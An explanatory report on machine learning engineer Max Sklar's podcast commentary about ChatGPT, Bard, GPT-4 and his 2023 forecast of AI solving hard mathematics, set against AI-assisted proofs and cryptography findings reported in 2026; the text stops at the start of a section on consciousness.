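# Max Sklar on ChatGPT and large language models: the Local Maximum episodes

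## Who is Max Sklar, and what is The Local Maximum?

Max Sklar is a machine learning engineer and the host of *The Local Maximum*, a podcast about AI, technology and society that began in 2018. In machine learning, programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Sklar had worked in the field for years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He discussed ChatGPT on the podcast within a week and kept returning to it, and to the large language models behind it, for the next two years.

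### Career

Sklar has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Yale and a master's in information systems from New York University (NYU), according to the About page of The Local Maximum. In *Spotify Shrinks, OpenAI Returns, and Household Robots Emerge*, a news episode from December 2023, Sklar recalled choosing the master's because it combined computer science with business, and because engineers also have to work out where the market will value their skills. "I haven't been very good at it, either," Sklar added. Sklar also took a class at NYU in automated deduction, the use of programs to find or check mathematical proofs.

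By 2008 Sklar was at Wireless Generation, an education software company where a whole team worked on moving data from Palm Pilots to desktop computers. Most of Sklar's machine learning work came later, at Foursquare, which made apps for finding and rating places. Sklar built the ten-point venue rating scale for Foursquare's City Guide and the Marsbot app, and later led work on a causality model for the company's advertising product. Such a model tries to estimate whether an ad brought a customer into a shop or whether the customer would have come anyway. The guest biography for *Generative AI's Tech Creative Revolution with Max Sklar* (2024), an interview on the podcast AI, Government, and the Future, also lists jobs at Luminary Media and, as a founding engineer, at Winware.ai.

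In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Sklar was looking for work and complaining on air about how many coding tests employers set. By June 2024, Sklar was preparing to teach NYU's course on data structures, the standard ways of organising information in a program, according to the episode notes in Play Podcasts' *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar*. Notes from September 2025 list Hopscotch Labs as current work, along with a product called Beebot, described as "coming SOON".

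These biographies don't mention Sklar working at a laboratory that trains large language models. Sklar knows from practice how engineers build and fit statistical models, which is relevant to questions about how these systems work. Sklar mostly had the same press reports as everyone else about events inside OpenAI, and reads them aloud and comments on them in the December 2023 episode.

### Bayesian inference and relative probability

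Bayesian inference has been part of the show since episode 0, which promised to explain how to update your beliefs. PodM8, a podcast directory, lists two episodes on it from successive weeks of 2022. Bayesian inference revises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. It multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

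Sklar gives listeners who join the mailing list a one-page cheat sheet for solving small problems of this kind with a table. Suppose a drawer holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of three heads | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.47 |
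| Fair coin | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0.53 |

The two products add up to 0.2125, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Three heads have raised the probability of the two-headed coin from 10% to 47%. The fair coin is still slightly more likely because fair coins were much more common in the drawer. A fourth head would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to 64%, and a single tail would rule it out.

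The division isn't needed to find which hypothesis is more probable, because the products are in the ratio 8 to 9 and dividing both by 0.2125 doesn't change that ratio. In *Relative Probability*, a January 2023 episode of The Local Maximum, Sklar told his co-host, Aaron, that practical Bayesian work often needs only such ratios. The common denominator always cancels, he said, so "let's make it official".

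Sklar had just done so in a paper. Sklar's *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces* (2022) bears the date 30 December 2022 and has no other author. The affiliation on it is Local Maximum Labs, Sklar's own label for research projects connected with the show. The paper starts from a gap in the standard theory of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. That theory gives every event a number between 0 and 1, and defines the probability of A given B as

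P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If B has probability zero, the fraction becomes 0/0 and has no value. Sklar borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If a random point on the globe lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the eastern hemisphere should be one half. But the equator is a line with no area, so a random point has probability zero of landing on it, and the formula gives no answer.

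Sklar's alternative makes the ratio between two outcomes the basic quantity and sets three axioms for it. Any outcome has a ratio of 1 to itself. Swapping two outcomes inverts their ratio. Ratios multiply along a chain, so if rain is four times as likely as snow and snow is five times as likely as hail, rain must be 20 times as likely as hail. Where two outcomes have no known ratio, a wildcard symbol replaces the number.

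In one of the paper's examples, outcome *a* has probability 1 − ε, *b* has ⅔ε and *c* has ⅓ε, and ε shrinks towards zero. In the limit, ordinary probability assigns 1 to *a* and 0 to both *b* and *c*, which loses the fact that *b* was twice as likely as *c*. A theory built on ratios keeps that fact, because the ratio of *b* to *c* stays at 2 as ε shrinks.

Sklar credits Alfréd Rényi with early axioms for conditional probability, and Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny with bringing relative probability into game theory. The paper sets out the finite case systematically and leaves infinite spaces for later. On the podcast, Sklar told Aaron that it contained "no great theorem, no great result", and he did not expect anyone to fix a machine learning problem by plugging it in.

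### How a language model produces text

A large language model also works with probabilities over a finite set of outcomes. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps. During training, software compares the network's predictions with the words that actually came next in an enormous number of passages, and each time adjusts the values slightly to give the right word a higher probability.

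In the January 2023 episode, Sklar described this general kind of training as a search through possible models that moves in whichever direction improves the ratio of probabilities fastest. Such a search can get stuck at the top of a small hill, where every step leads down, even though there is a higher hill elsewhere. Mathematicians call the top of the small hill a local maximum, which gives the podcast its name. Sklar also applies the phrase to people whose strategy has taken them as far as it can and who need a new one.

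A model trained only on text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question. That is why there is a second stage, in which people test the model and adjust its responses to make them more coherent, as Sophie Bushwick explained on a Scientific American podcast. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used people's judgements of which answers were better to tune a GPT model for conversation, and put it on a free web page where anyone could ask questions and follow-ups. Fluent language models had existed for some years, but ChatGPT made one easy to use for people who had never written code.

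### The show

Sklar set out to cover AI and machine learning in terms "that an average person can understand", as the About page puts it, alongside current events and conversations with engineers and entrepreneurs. The page dates from Sklar's time at Foursquare, before ChatGPT. In it, Sklar calls the AI of the day "really really smart" but narrow, meaning good at particular tasks, and contrasts it with general AI. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

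Some episodes are solo news updates. The one from December 2023 covers layoffs at Spotify, the fight over OpenAI's leadership and a household robot in half an hour. In others Sklar talks with Aaron Bell, an aerospace systems engineer with a degree from MIT. The two made a film together in high school in 2002. Bell often asks the questions, and in the relative probability episode he repeatedly interrupted the details to ask Sklar what the idea was good for. They also make predictions together, and on a retreat at Sturbridge Village, Massachusetts, in October 2023 they reviewed their best and worst earlier ones. The remaining episodes are interviews, many with founders and authors.

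AI is only one of the show's subjects. For the second half of 2023, PodM8 lists episodes on antitrust cases, the design of the US Senate, war in the Middle East and the dating of the Exodus. Sklar often discusses language models alongside very different subjects in the same episode. The episode that discusses GPT-4 also covers a *New York Times* article about podcasters and a run of bank failures.

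### Episodes on language models and AI

The show's website has full transcripts of episode 263, on relative probability, and episode 306, the December 2023 news update. They record who said what but are rough in places. The second, for example, misspells the surname of OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever in two ways. Sklar's Substack page for episode 263 has only a couple of lines of description, so the website is the better place to look.

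For the other episodes below, this report relies on short episode notes or just a title. The Rumble page for *Revamping Dental Tech with Melissa LuVisi*, on the show's video channel, also has notes for episodes from 2022 and 2023. Metacast's *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar* has notes from October 2023 to December 2024. Where no notes were found, the title and date come from PodM8. The notes give the topic of a conversation but rarely what Sklar or Aaron concluded.

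| Episode | Date | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | February 2022 | "Artificial Consciousness Controversy", about a tweet by Sutskever | Title, and Sklar's recollection in 306 |
| 230 | 14 June 2022 | "Another Google AI Spat, Self Awareness, and the Eliza Effect" | Title |
| 255 | 6 December 2022 | With Aaron: the launch of ChatGPT and its possible uses | Notes |
| 260 | 10 January 2023 | With Aaron: predictions about generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and self-driving cars | Notes |
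| 261 | 18 January 2023 | "Generative AI's Grand Entrance" | Title |
| 262 | 24 January 2023 | "Category Theory, Google Responds, and Another Covid Retro" | Title |
| 268 | 7 March 2023 | "Pascal's Mugging, Doomsday Clocks, and the AGI Debate" | Title |
| 270 | 21 March 2023 | The release of GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model | Notes |
| 273 | 12 April 2023 | "Stop Making AI Boring" | Title |
| 278 | 17 May 2023 | "Proof of Stake, Map Powers, and Google answer OpenAI" | Title |
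| 286 | 12 July 2023 | A 25-year-old bet about consciousness; the "reverse Turing Test" | Notes |
| 288 | 25 July 2023 | With Aaron: the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that AI threatens humanity's existence | Notes |
| 304 | 21 November 2023 | OpenAI's board votes to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman | Notes |
| 306 | 6 December 2023 | Solo: Altman's return, and Q*, an OpenAI project said to concern mathematical reasoning | Transcript |
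| 314 | 27 February 2024 | AI video, context windows (how much text a model can take in at once), Google's trouble with Gemini's images | Notes |
| 321 | 1 July 2024 | Guest Itamar Friedman of Codium.ai: the rise of language models | Notes |
| 322 | 16 July 2024 | Guest On Freund of Wilco: software development after AI | Notes |
| 323 | 9 August 2024 | With Aaron: Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and the prospect of AGI by the end of the decade | Notes |
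| 324 | 19 August 2024 | With Aaron: Kurzweil on accelerating returns, nanotechnology and longevity | Notes |
| 325 | 28 August 2024 | Guest Eric Daimler of Conexus: promise and pitfalls of the newest AI | Notes |
| 326 | 24 October 2024 | Guest James Barnes: an AI app that helps people tell their life stories | Notes |
| 327 | 2 December 2024 | Guest Graham Morehead: "artificial thought" and working with AI | Notes |
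| 328 | 1 September 2025 | With Aaron: restarting the show, and whether books are still worth reading in the AI era | Notes |

Five of the last eight episodes on the list are interviews, so they contain less of Sklar's own commentary than their number suggests. Going by the numbering, he released 51 episodes of all kinds in 2023, 18 in 2024 and one in 2025. He released none for nine months after the Morehead interview in December 2024. Episode 328 was billed as a hangout about reading habits, with more specific topics to come, and its notes mention teaching and having less time.

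In June 2026, Play Podcasts still listed 330 episodes, with episode 328 as the newest. The Substack does not seem to have published essays in place of new episodes, since Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed 331 issues in April 2026, almost exactly one per episode.

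## What did Sklar say ChatGPT and GPT-4 could and could not do?

### The first months

Sklar and Aaron first discussed ChatGPT on The Local Maximum on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI put it online. The show's notes call it a "product demo" and mention its "potential applications" without listing any.

Someone on the show asked ChatGPT for an amusing episode title, and it produced "AI's Got Chat: The Rise of chatGPT". According to the notes, this "doesn't make sense 100%". The first half looks like a play on the television show *America's Got Talent*, but the pun doesn't work because people don't normally speak of having "chat". The second half resembles the subtitles of many books. A model that has learned to predict text from countless titles can easily imitate their form, but producing a pun that works is harder.

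Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to an account the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Sklar had already made an episode about GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier models, and *Predictions Panel on Decentralization, Language Models, and Post-COVID* had language models on its agenda alongside the future of New York City. On 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's launch, he was talking about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which was a much less successful attempt at conversation with computers. Amazon was about to lay off staff working on Alexa, which was costing the company a reported $10 billion a year. Sklar still believed that such devices had a future.

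In episode 260, from January 2023, Sklar and Aaron made short-, medium- and long-term predictions about generative AI and self-driving cars. The episode's notes don't include the predictions themselves. Two later episodes might have scored them, but there is no score in the notes for either. In October 2023 the pair reviewed their best and worst predictions, but according to Sklar's notes these came from earlier retreats, whereas episode 260 was a New Year show. In January 2024, when the short-term predictions would have been a year old, they looked back at the most interesting episodes of 2023.

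The show continued to cover generative AI for the next two weeks. Episode 261 was titled "Generative AI's Grand Entrance", and The Local Maximum's *Category Theory, Google Responds, and Another Covid Retro* covered Google's first moves in response to ChatGPT, along with layoffs. Sklar also asked in that episode whether category theory would become more important in the age of AI. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies things through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. For example, a map from addresses to coordinates can be combined with a map from coordinates to photographs to give a map from addresses to photographs, and a mathematician can reason about the combination without knowing how either part works.

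Episode 270 discussed GPT-4 on 21 March 2023, a week after the model's release. The episode notes emphasize that it arrived "just months after chatGPT shook the world of AI and tech". The episode's title, which begins "Exciting and Terrifying", also covers the bank runs, so that phrase should not be read as Sklar's verdict on GPT-4.

### Bard and the horoscope

Sklar's most detailed recorded test of a chatbot was of Google's Bard, a direct competitor to ChatGPT, in May 2023. He said Google had been "under fire", "including from this very podcast", for failing to bring out a convincing answer to ChatGPT. Google presented several AI products, including Bard, at its annual developer conference on 10 May.

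In *Proof of Stake, Map Powers, and Google answer OpenAI*, Sklar said Bard had one clear advantage over ChatGPT, which was that it could read the internet. He said ChatGPT's information stopped about two years earlier. A language model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. A chatbot with web access does this by fetching pages and adding their text to the user's question, so the model can use that text in its answer.

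The same access let Bard look at software projects online. Amjad Masad had written on Twitter that Bard could read a user's projects on the code-hosting sites Replit or GitHub "in less than a second and make suggestions". Sklar tried this with his own project, Newmap, for which he was developing a programming language. Bard praised the project, encouraged him to keep going, called the code a little complex, and recommended cleaning it up and adding documentation. Sklar compared the reply to a horoscope because it seemed to be about his project but "can almost apply to any project".

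The Bayesian arithmetic that Sklar teaches on the show explains why such advice is weak evidence that Bard had studied the code. Suppose a program would recommend more documentation nine times out of ten, whether it had studied the code or knew only that the project was software. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the advice doesn't change the probability that Bard had studied the code. A comment on a bug in a particular function would be much stronger evidence, because a program that hadn't seen the function would be unlikely to guess the bug.

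Bard also summarised what the project did, and Sklar thought the summary fairly good until he noticed that it "kind of gave me the first two sentences of my readme", the file that introduces a project. The summary suggests that Bard had accessed the right project, which was not clear from its advice alone, but Bard could have repeated the readme without understanding the program.

He concluded that reading a project was "a compelling use case" but "not that impressive yet", and saw no reason to switch to Bard. He was happy with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and its interface for most of his uses, which he didn't specify. He didn't describe giving ChatGPT the same project to review, so his view of Bard was an impression from trying it "a bit" rather than a direct comparison.

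Sklar reacted similarly to the other Google product he discussed, an "immersive view" in Google Maps that the company promised would use AI to show a traveller's whole route in advance. He called this exciting but added, "Let's see if it lives up to the promises." At Foursquare in 2011 and 2012, he and his colleagues had talked about what maps would look like in ten years, and he had expected something far more impressive than what arrived.

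He raised a different limit in December 2023, after a talk by Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, who wrote a history of data science. An audience member had asked whether people would come to treat the output of AI models as the truth. Wiggins answered that the people who build models know how many subjective decisions go into them. Sklar agreed, and told listeners of The Local Maximum that people outside the field often see a model as "some kind of magic box". ChatGPT is a good example of Wiggins's point because OpenAI tuned it on people's judgements.

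### OpenAI's lead

By episode 306, which covered Sam Altman's return as chief executive, Sklar thought OpenAI had a great shot at becoming "one of the next trillion dollar companies". Most of his reasons were about how hard it would be for customers to leave.

Sklar said that "people are really getting addicted to ChatGPT", but gave no figures. His second reason was that other companies were building OpenAI's models into their own products through its application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. Once a company uses somebody's API, Sklar said, it needs "a very good reason to switch". Its developers would have to change their code and test the product again, because two models will often respond differently to the same instructions.

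But Sklar thought OpenAI would "probably not" own AI entirely. He thought it had "a pretty strong lead on their initial product", but that first products sometimes lose to later ones. He left open whether other companies would catch up over the next couple of years, and expected AI to lead to new, smaller companies as well.

By late 2026 Anthropic and Google had caught up and were selling models that competed with OpenAI's best, and heavy users could switch between the companies' models within a single job. Willison (2026) described doing this in September, when he needed to draw some local political boundaries on a map and save the result as an image. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to suggest a tool. The model built one, which he then improved with Anthropic's Claude Code and Fable 5.1.

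That is a fair example against the idea that ChatGPT users would find it hard to leave, though Willison hadn't left, and in the same post he was pleased with how well ChatGPT could find and combine boundary data. It is less relevant to Sklar's argument about APIs, because Willison was making one small tool by hand and could carry the code from one company's model to the other's. A business with thousands of customers relying on a particular model has more to test before it switches. But instructions to a language model are mostly in plain English and also work with competing models, so a language model is easier to replace than most software that companies use through an API.

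Google's position had changed most since Sklar tested Bard. In 2023 he complained that Google couldn't produce a compelling product. When Google added a model called Neon to its Gemini 4 range in late 2026, Willison (2026) complained that the range had become confusing because it had so many models at such odd prices. Two other models in the range, Argon and Carbon, were on sale at an introductory discount, and their prices were due to double on 1 December.

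### Programming and jobs

In 2021, well before ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated a system that turned instructions in ordinary language into a program. Sklar covered the demonstration in episode 187, under the questions "What does this mean, and where will it be useful?"

A language model can do this because the text it learns from includes a lot of code, and programmers often write a line of English above code to explain it. Given the line "sort the customers by date of last order", the model predicts the code that would probably come next. Probable code can still be wrong, and a single wrong character may stop a program from running. With the early systems, a person had to run the code, read the error message and ask for a correction. The coding agents of 2026 repeat those steps themselves until the program passes its tests.

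In December 2023, Sklar discussed the loss of engineering jobs without citing AI as a cause. Spotify had just announced that it would lay off 17% of its staff, about 1,500 people, including engineers. Sklar said that technology companies had spent the 2010s hiring as many engineers as they could, that this had "reached its limit", and that the market was now moving people to where they were more useful. He did not think the decline would continue indefinitely, but he thought that for the time being engineers would do better at small companies than at large ones, unless they could get work in AI research.

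In January 2024 Sklar was a guest on AI, Government, and the Future, where the conversation covered generative AI's effect on creativity and whether regulation might hold back innovation. The notes for his own episode 314, in February, end with the question "Will we be replaced by AI?" and give no answer. That episode also covered the growth of context windows, which matters a good deal to programmers. A model with a large window can take in much more of a program than the page or two of code that fits in a small one, so it has a better chance of detecting that a change in one file will break something in another.

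That July Sklar discussed the subject with two people who ran companies in the field. He talked with Itamar Friedman of Codium.ai about philosophical ideas that might help people get the most out of language models. Wilco's On Freund discussed how developers' roles were changing, why experience with real problems matters, and the need to keep learning new skills. Freund's topics all assume there will still be developers, but the notes don't record Sklar's view on that.

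Two years later, one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Such a job would have been hard to imagine from Sklar's experience with Bard. Jarred Sumner described the move in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026).

That comes to almost 49,000 lines a day. Someone reading for eight hours would have to get through about 100 lines a minute to keep up, so the engineer can't have checked the work the usual way, by reading it all. But a rewrite is an unusually good job for AI, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, and an engineer can run both and compare the results. A new product can't be checked this way, because somebody first has to decide what it should do.

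Friedman, whose company is now called Qodo, has since argued that reading every line is the wrong way to check such work. In Tech Lead Journal's *The Future of Code Review*, he proposed that engineers instead review the rules that AI agents follow, the procedures for checking quality and the records of what the agents did. Friedman sells tools for this purpose, so he stands to gain if engineers agree, but at 100 lines a minute it is hard to see what else a single supervisor could do.

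It is still unclear whether AI will replace programmers. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison predicted that within a year it would become "undeniable" that language models write good code. He expected the effect on jobs to be clear within three years, by about the start of 2029, but did not predict what it would be. He described the question as a case of the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Cheaper code could increase demand for software in the same way. If each engineer can produce five times as much, the number of jobs will fall unless people want five times as much software.

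## What did Sklar expect AI to do in mathematics?

In December 2023 Sklar predicted that AI would solve a string of mathematical problems that people could not, perhaps within 20 years. AI helped settle the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than three years later. Sklar spent a few minutes on the forecast in episode 306 of The Local Maximum, while discussing an OpenAI project called Q*. Rumours had linked Q* to the fight over Altman's job and exaggerated it into AGI. Based on an article in MIT Technology Review, Sklar thought Q* was OpenAI's model for mathematics. He understood that it involved learning, planning and reasoning, "which of course you need for automated deduction", the subject he had studied at NYU.

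### How a program looks for a proof

A proof is a chain of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can search for a proof by applying the rules in every possible way until it reaches the statement to be proved.

Suppose a program has two rules: x + y = y + x, and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). It has to prove that (a + b) + c equals (c + b) + a. Three steps are enough:

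1. (a + b) + c = c + (a + b), by swapping the outer terms.
2. c + (a + b) = c + (b + a), by swapping a and b.
3. c + (b + a) = (c + b) + a, by moving the brackets.

Any sum of three letters allows three moves: two swaps and one change of brackets. That makes 27 sequences of three moves, four of which reach the goal, and a computer can try them all in an instant. But the number of ways to write the sum rises from 12 with three letters to 120 with four and more than 17 billion with ten. These two rules also can't introduce anything new, whereas proofs in research mathematics often depend on an object that isn't in the original problem, such as an extra line in a geometrical figure. There is no limit to the objects a program could try.

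Longer proofs are harder to find by trying every sequence of steps. If there are ten choices at every step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a program trying a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. The hard part is picking out the most promising choices at each step. If the program could narrow each step to two choices, and the right one was always among them, it would have about a million sequences left, which it could try in about a thousandth of a second.

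### Sklar's argument and forecast

Sklar thought that a program could do a lot of mathematics by algorithm. But he said that for the highest-level proofs, algorithms and "randomly searching for correct statements can only take you so far", and that those proofs also require creativity, planning and intuition.

The arithmetic supports him on random search. It is less clear how far a well-designed algorithm can go without anything we would call intuition. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which concerns the axioms of Boolean algebra and had been open since the 1930s, by manipulating equations much as in the example above. But that problem was unusually well suited to a program, because its statement and proof both consist of short equations.

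Sklar then said he expected machines, including language models, to make "great collaborators" for people trying to automate mathematics. He didn't explain why, but one good reason is that a language model can rank the possible next steps of a proof as it ranks possible next words, using what it has learned from the proofs in its training text. It will sometimes suggest a wrong step, which wastes some time but can't produce a false theorem if another program checks the proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, comes with such a checker. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes it as testing whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

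Still, Sklar said, this was "hardly Artificial General Intelligence".

Sklar said that some of today's hardest mathematical problems "are not solvable at all". For example, the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, so a program searching for a proof from those axioms would never find one. He expected AI to solve "a string of" other problems that people could not, "probably very soon, but very soon in mathematics is 20 years". He thought most of the solutions would have no practical applications for quite a while. His example was the Riemann hypothesis. Solving it would be a breakthrough, but he wished he knew more about what the solution would be good for, and hoped it would "not break encryption".

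### The string of proofs in 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 up to a million, comes out roughly 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate can't grow much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum

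ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is one half.

This still looked out of reach in August 2026. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but in the process had raised a longstanding proven minimum for the share of zeros that obey it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called that result a major advance on prime numbers but judged the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

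On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture. This form keeps the zeros out of a certain strip but doesn't place them all on the line. Human experts had already worked through that proof.

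On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 100 lines a minute, the pace needed to keep up with the Bun rewrite, would take one person 354 eight-hour days. Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

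Volunteers checked the proof within a day. A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem if someone has written the statement incorrectly. The Lean and Mathlib communities explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The theorem matched the Mathlib statement, which number theorists had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

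Two weeks later OpenAI added another. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has that sphere's smooth structure. An exception would be a space that one can deform continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary sphere. In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI showed that such exceptions exist. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean checker accepted the proof for one. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

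The string of results Sklar expected came 17 years before his 20 years were up. This doesn't strictly contradict him, since he was explaining what "very soon" means in a slow-moving field. But someone who expected these results by 2026 would probably not have mentioned 20 years. Forecasters with far more evidence made the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that they "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Sklar gave no date for the Riemann hypothesis itself.

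It is harder to test whether people *can't* solve these problems. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but some were still trying. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Masullo described it as far from ready. Nobody can now find out how long people would have needed without AI.

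### Encryption

Sklar said that if the Riemann hypothesis did break encryption, it would cause trouble for banking, internet security and international security. He recalled that the television comedy *Silicon Valley* ended similarly, when the characters' AI broke encryption and they had to decide what to do.

The proof has had no such effect. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptography blogger Sophie Schmieg says it means "nothing at all" for cryptography. For example, in RSA, a widely used system, a program picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, and an attacker has to recover the primes. The Riemann hypothesis describes how many primes there are, which doesn't help the attacker find the two that were multiplied.

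RSA does need this branch of mathematics to estimate how long it takes to find a prime by testing random numbers. The prime number theorem, which dates from 1896, already provides that estimate. About one in 710 numbers of 1,024 binary digits is prime, so a program that tries only odd numbers should expect to test about 355. A tighter limit on the error makes no practical difference. If an attack worked only because the hypothesis is true, it would work even without a proof.

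AI did find weaknesses in encryption, however. The US government referred to them in an announcement on 2 December, 12 days after the Riemann proof. Three days later, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies do not connect them with the Riemann proof, and say they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. They haven't named the affected systems or published their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell what kind of mathematics was involved.

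OpenAI and Anthropic faced roughly the choice Sklar remembered from *Silicon Valley*. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that a "cryptography apocalypse" was not imminent.

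This is the only part of Sklar's forecast that looks too cautious about what would happen as well as when. He was probably right that most famous conjectures would have few uses at first. The Riemann proof changes nothing for encryption, and an exotic four-dimensional sphere has no obvious use outside mathematics. But AI has also made discoveries in less famous mathematics that people had to act on immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to newer cryptographic standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

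### Creativity, collaboration and AGI

Sklar complained about algorithms and random search, but a minute later he predicted that AI would solve problems people couldn't. These remarks are consistent if AI can supply some of the creativity, planning and intuition that older provers lacked. The 2026 proofs don't refute him, because he didn't say that machines could never be creative enough for the hardest mathematics.

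The Riemann proof fits this reading fairly well. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. "Great collaborators" is a good description of this process, since the planning was at least partly human and at least one important idea came from the model.

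It describes some of the other results less well, because they involved little collaboration. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each.

The Poincaré result is somewhere in between. OpenAI gave two proofs. The one that Lean has checked uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that this second proof followed a programme the three had helped to develop. People had therefore provided much of its plan before the AI began.

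Scale achieves little by itself, which weakens a possible objection that 10,000 agents working for 88 hours is just an enormous search and needs no creativity. By the earlier arithmetic, with ten choices at each step, 10,000 times as much computing adds only four steps to the length of proof a program can find by trying everything. The agents certainly did a lot of searching, but something in these models must be picking out promising steps extremely well. Whether to call that intuition depends partly on what the word means. For the Riemann proof, the question will be easier to answer once mathematicians have extracted the ideas from the code, which Scott Aaronson, another of the people Torres cites, expects to take years.

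So the results count against the pace Sklar expected much more than against his view of what hard proofs require.

His remark about AGI is more open to challenge. The Riemann proof came from Claude, a general language model that also rewrites software, whereas in 2023 it was natural to imagine Q* as a specialised mathematics machine whose success would reveal little about other kinds of work. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This is a serious argument, but it covers only work with a reliable test. Lean can check each step of a model's reasoning, but no equivalent check exists for running a school or choosing a research question. AGI, as most people define it, would have to do those things too, so Sklar's "hardly" is still defensible for mathematical ability alone.

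## What did Sklar regard as hype?

Sklar called the idea that OpenAI's models might be conscious "ridiculous". He was gentler about talk of AGI, which he attributed to the usual urge to exaggerate a very good product. He also discussed the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, but his conclusion isn't in the surviving notes.

### Consciousness

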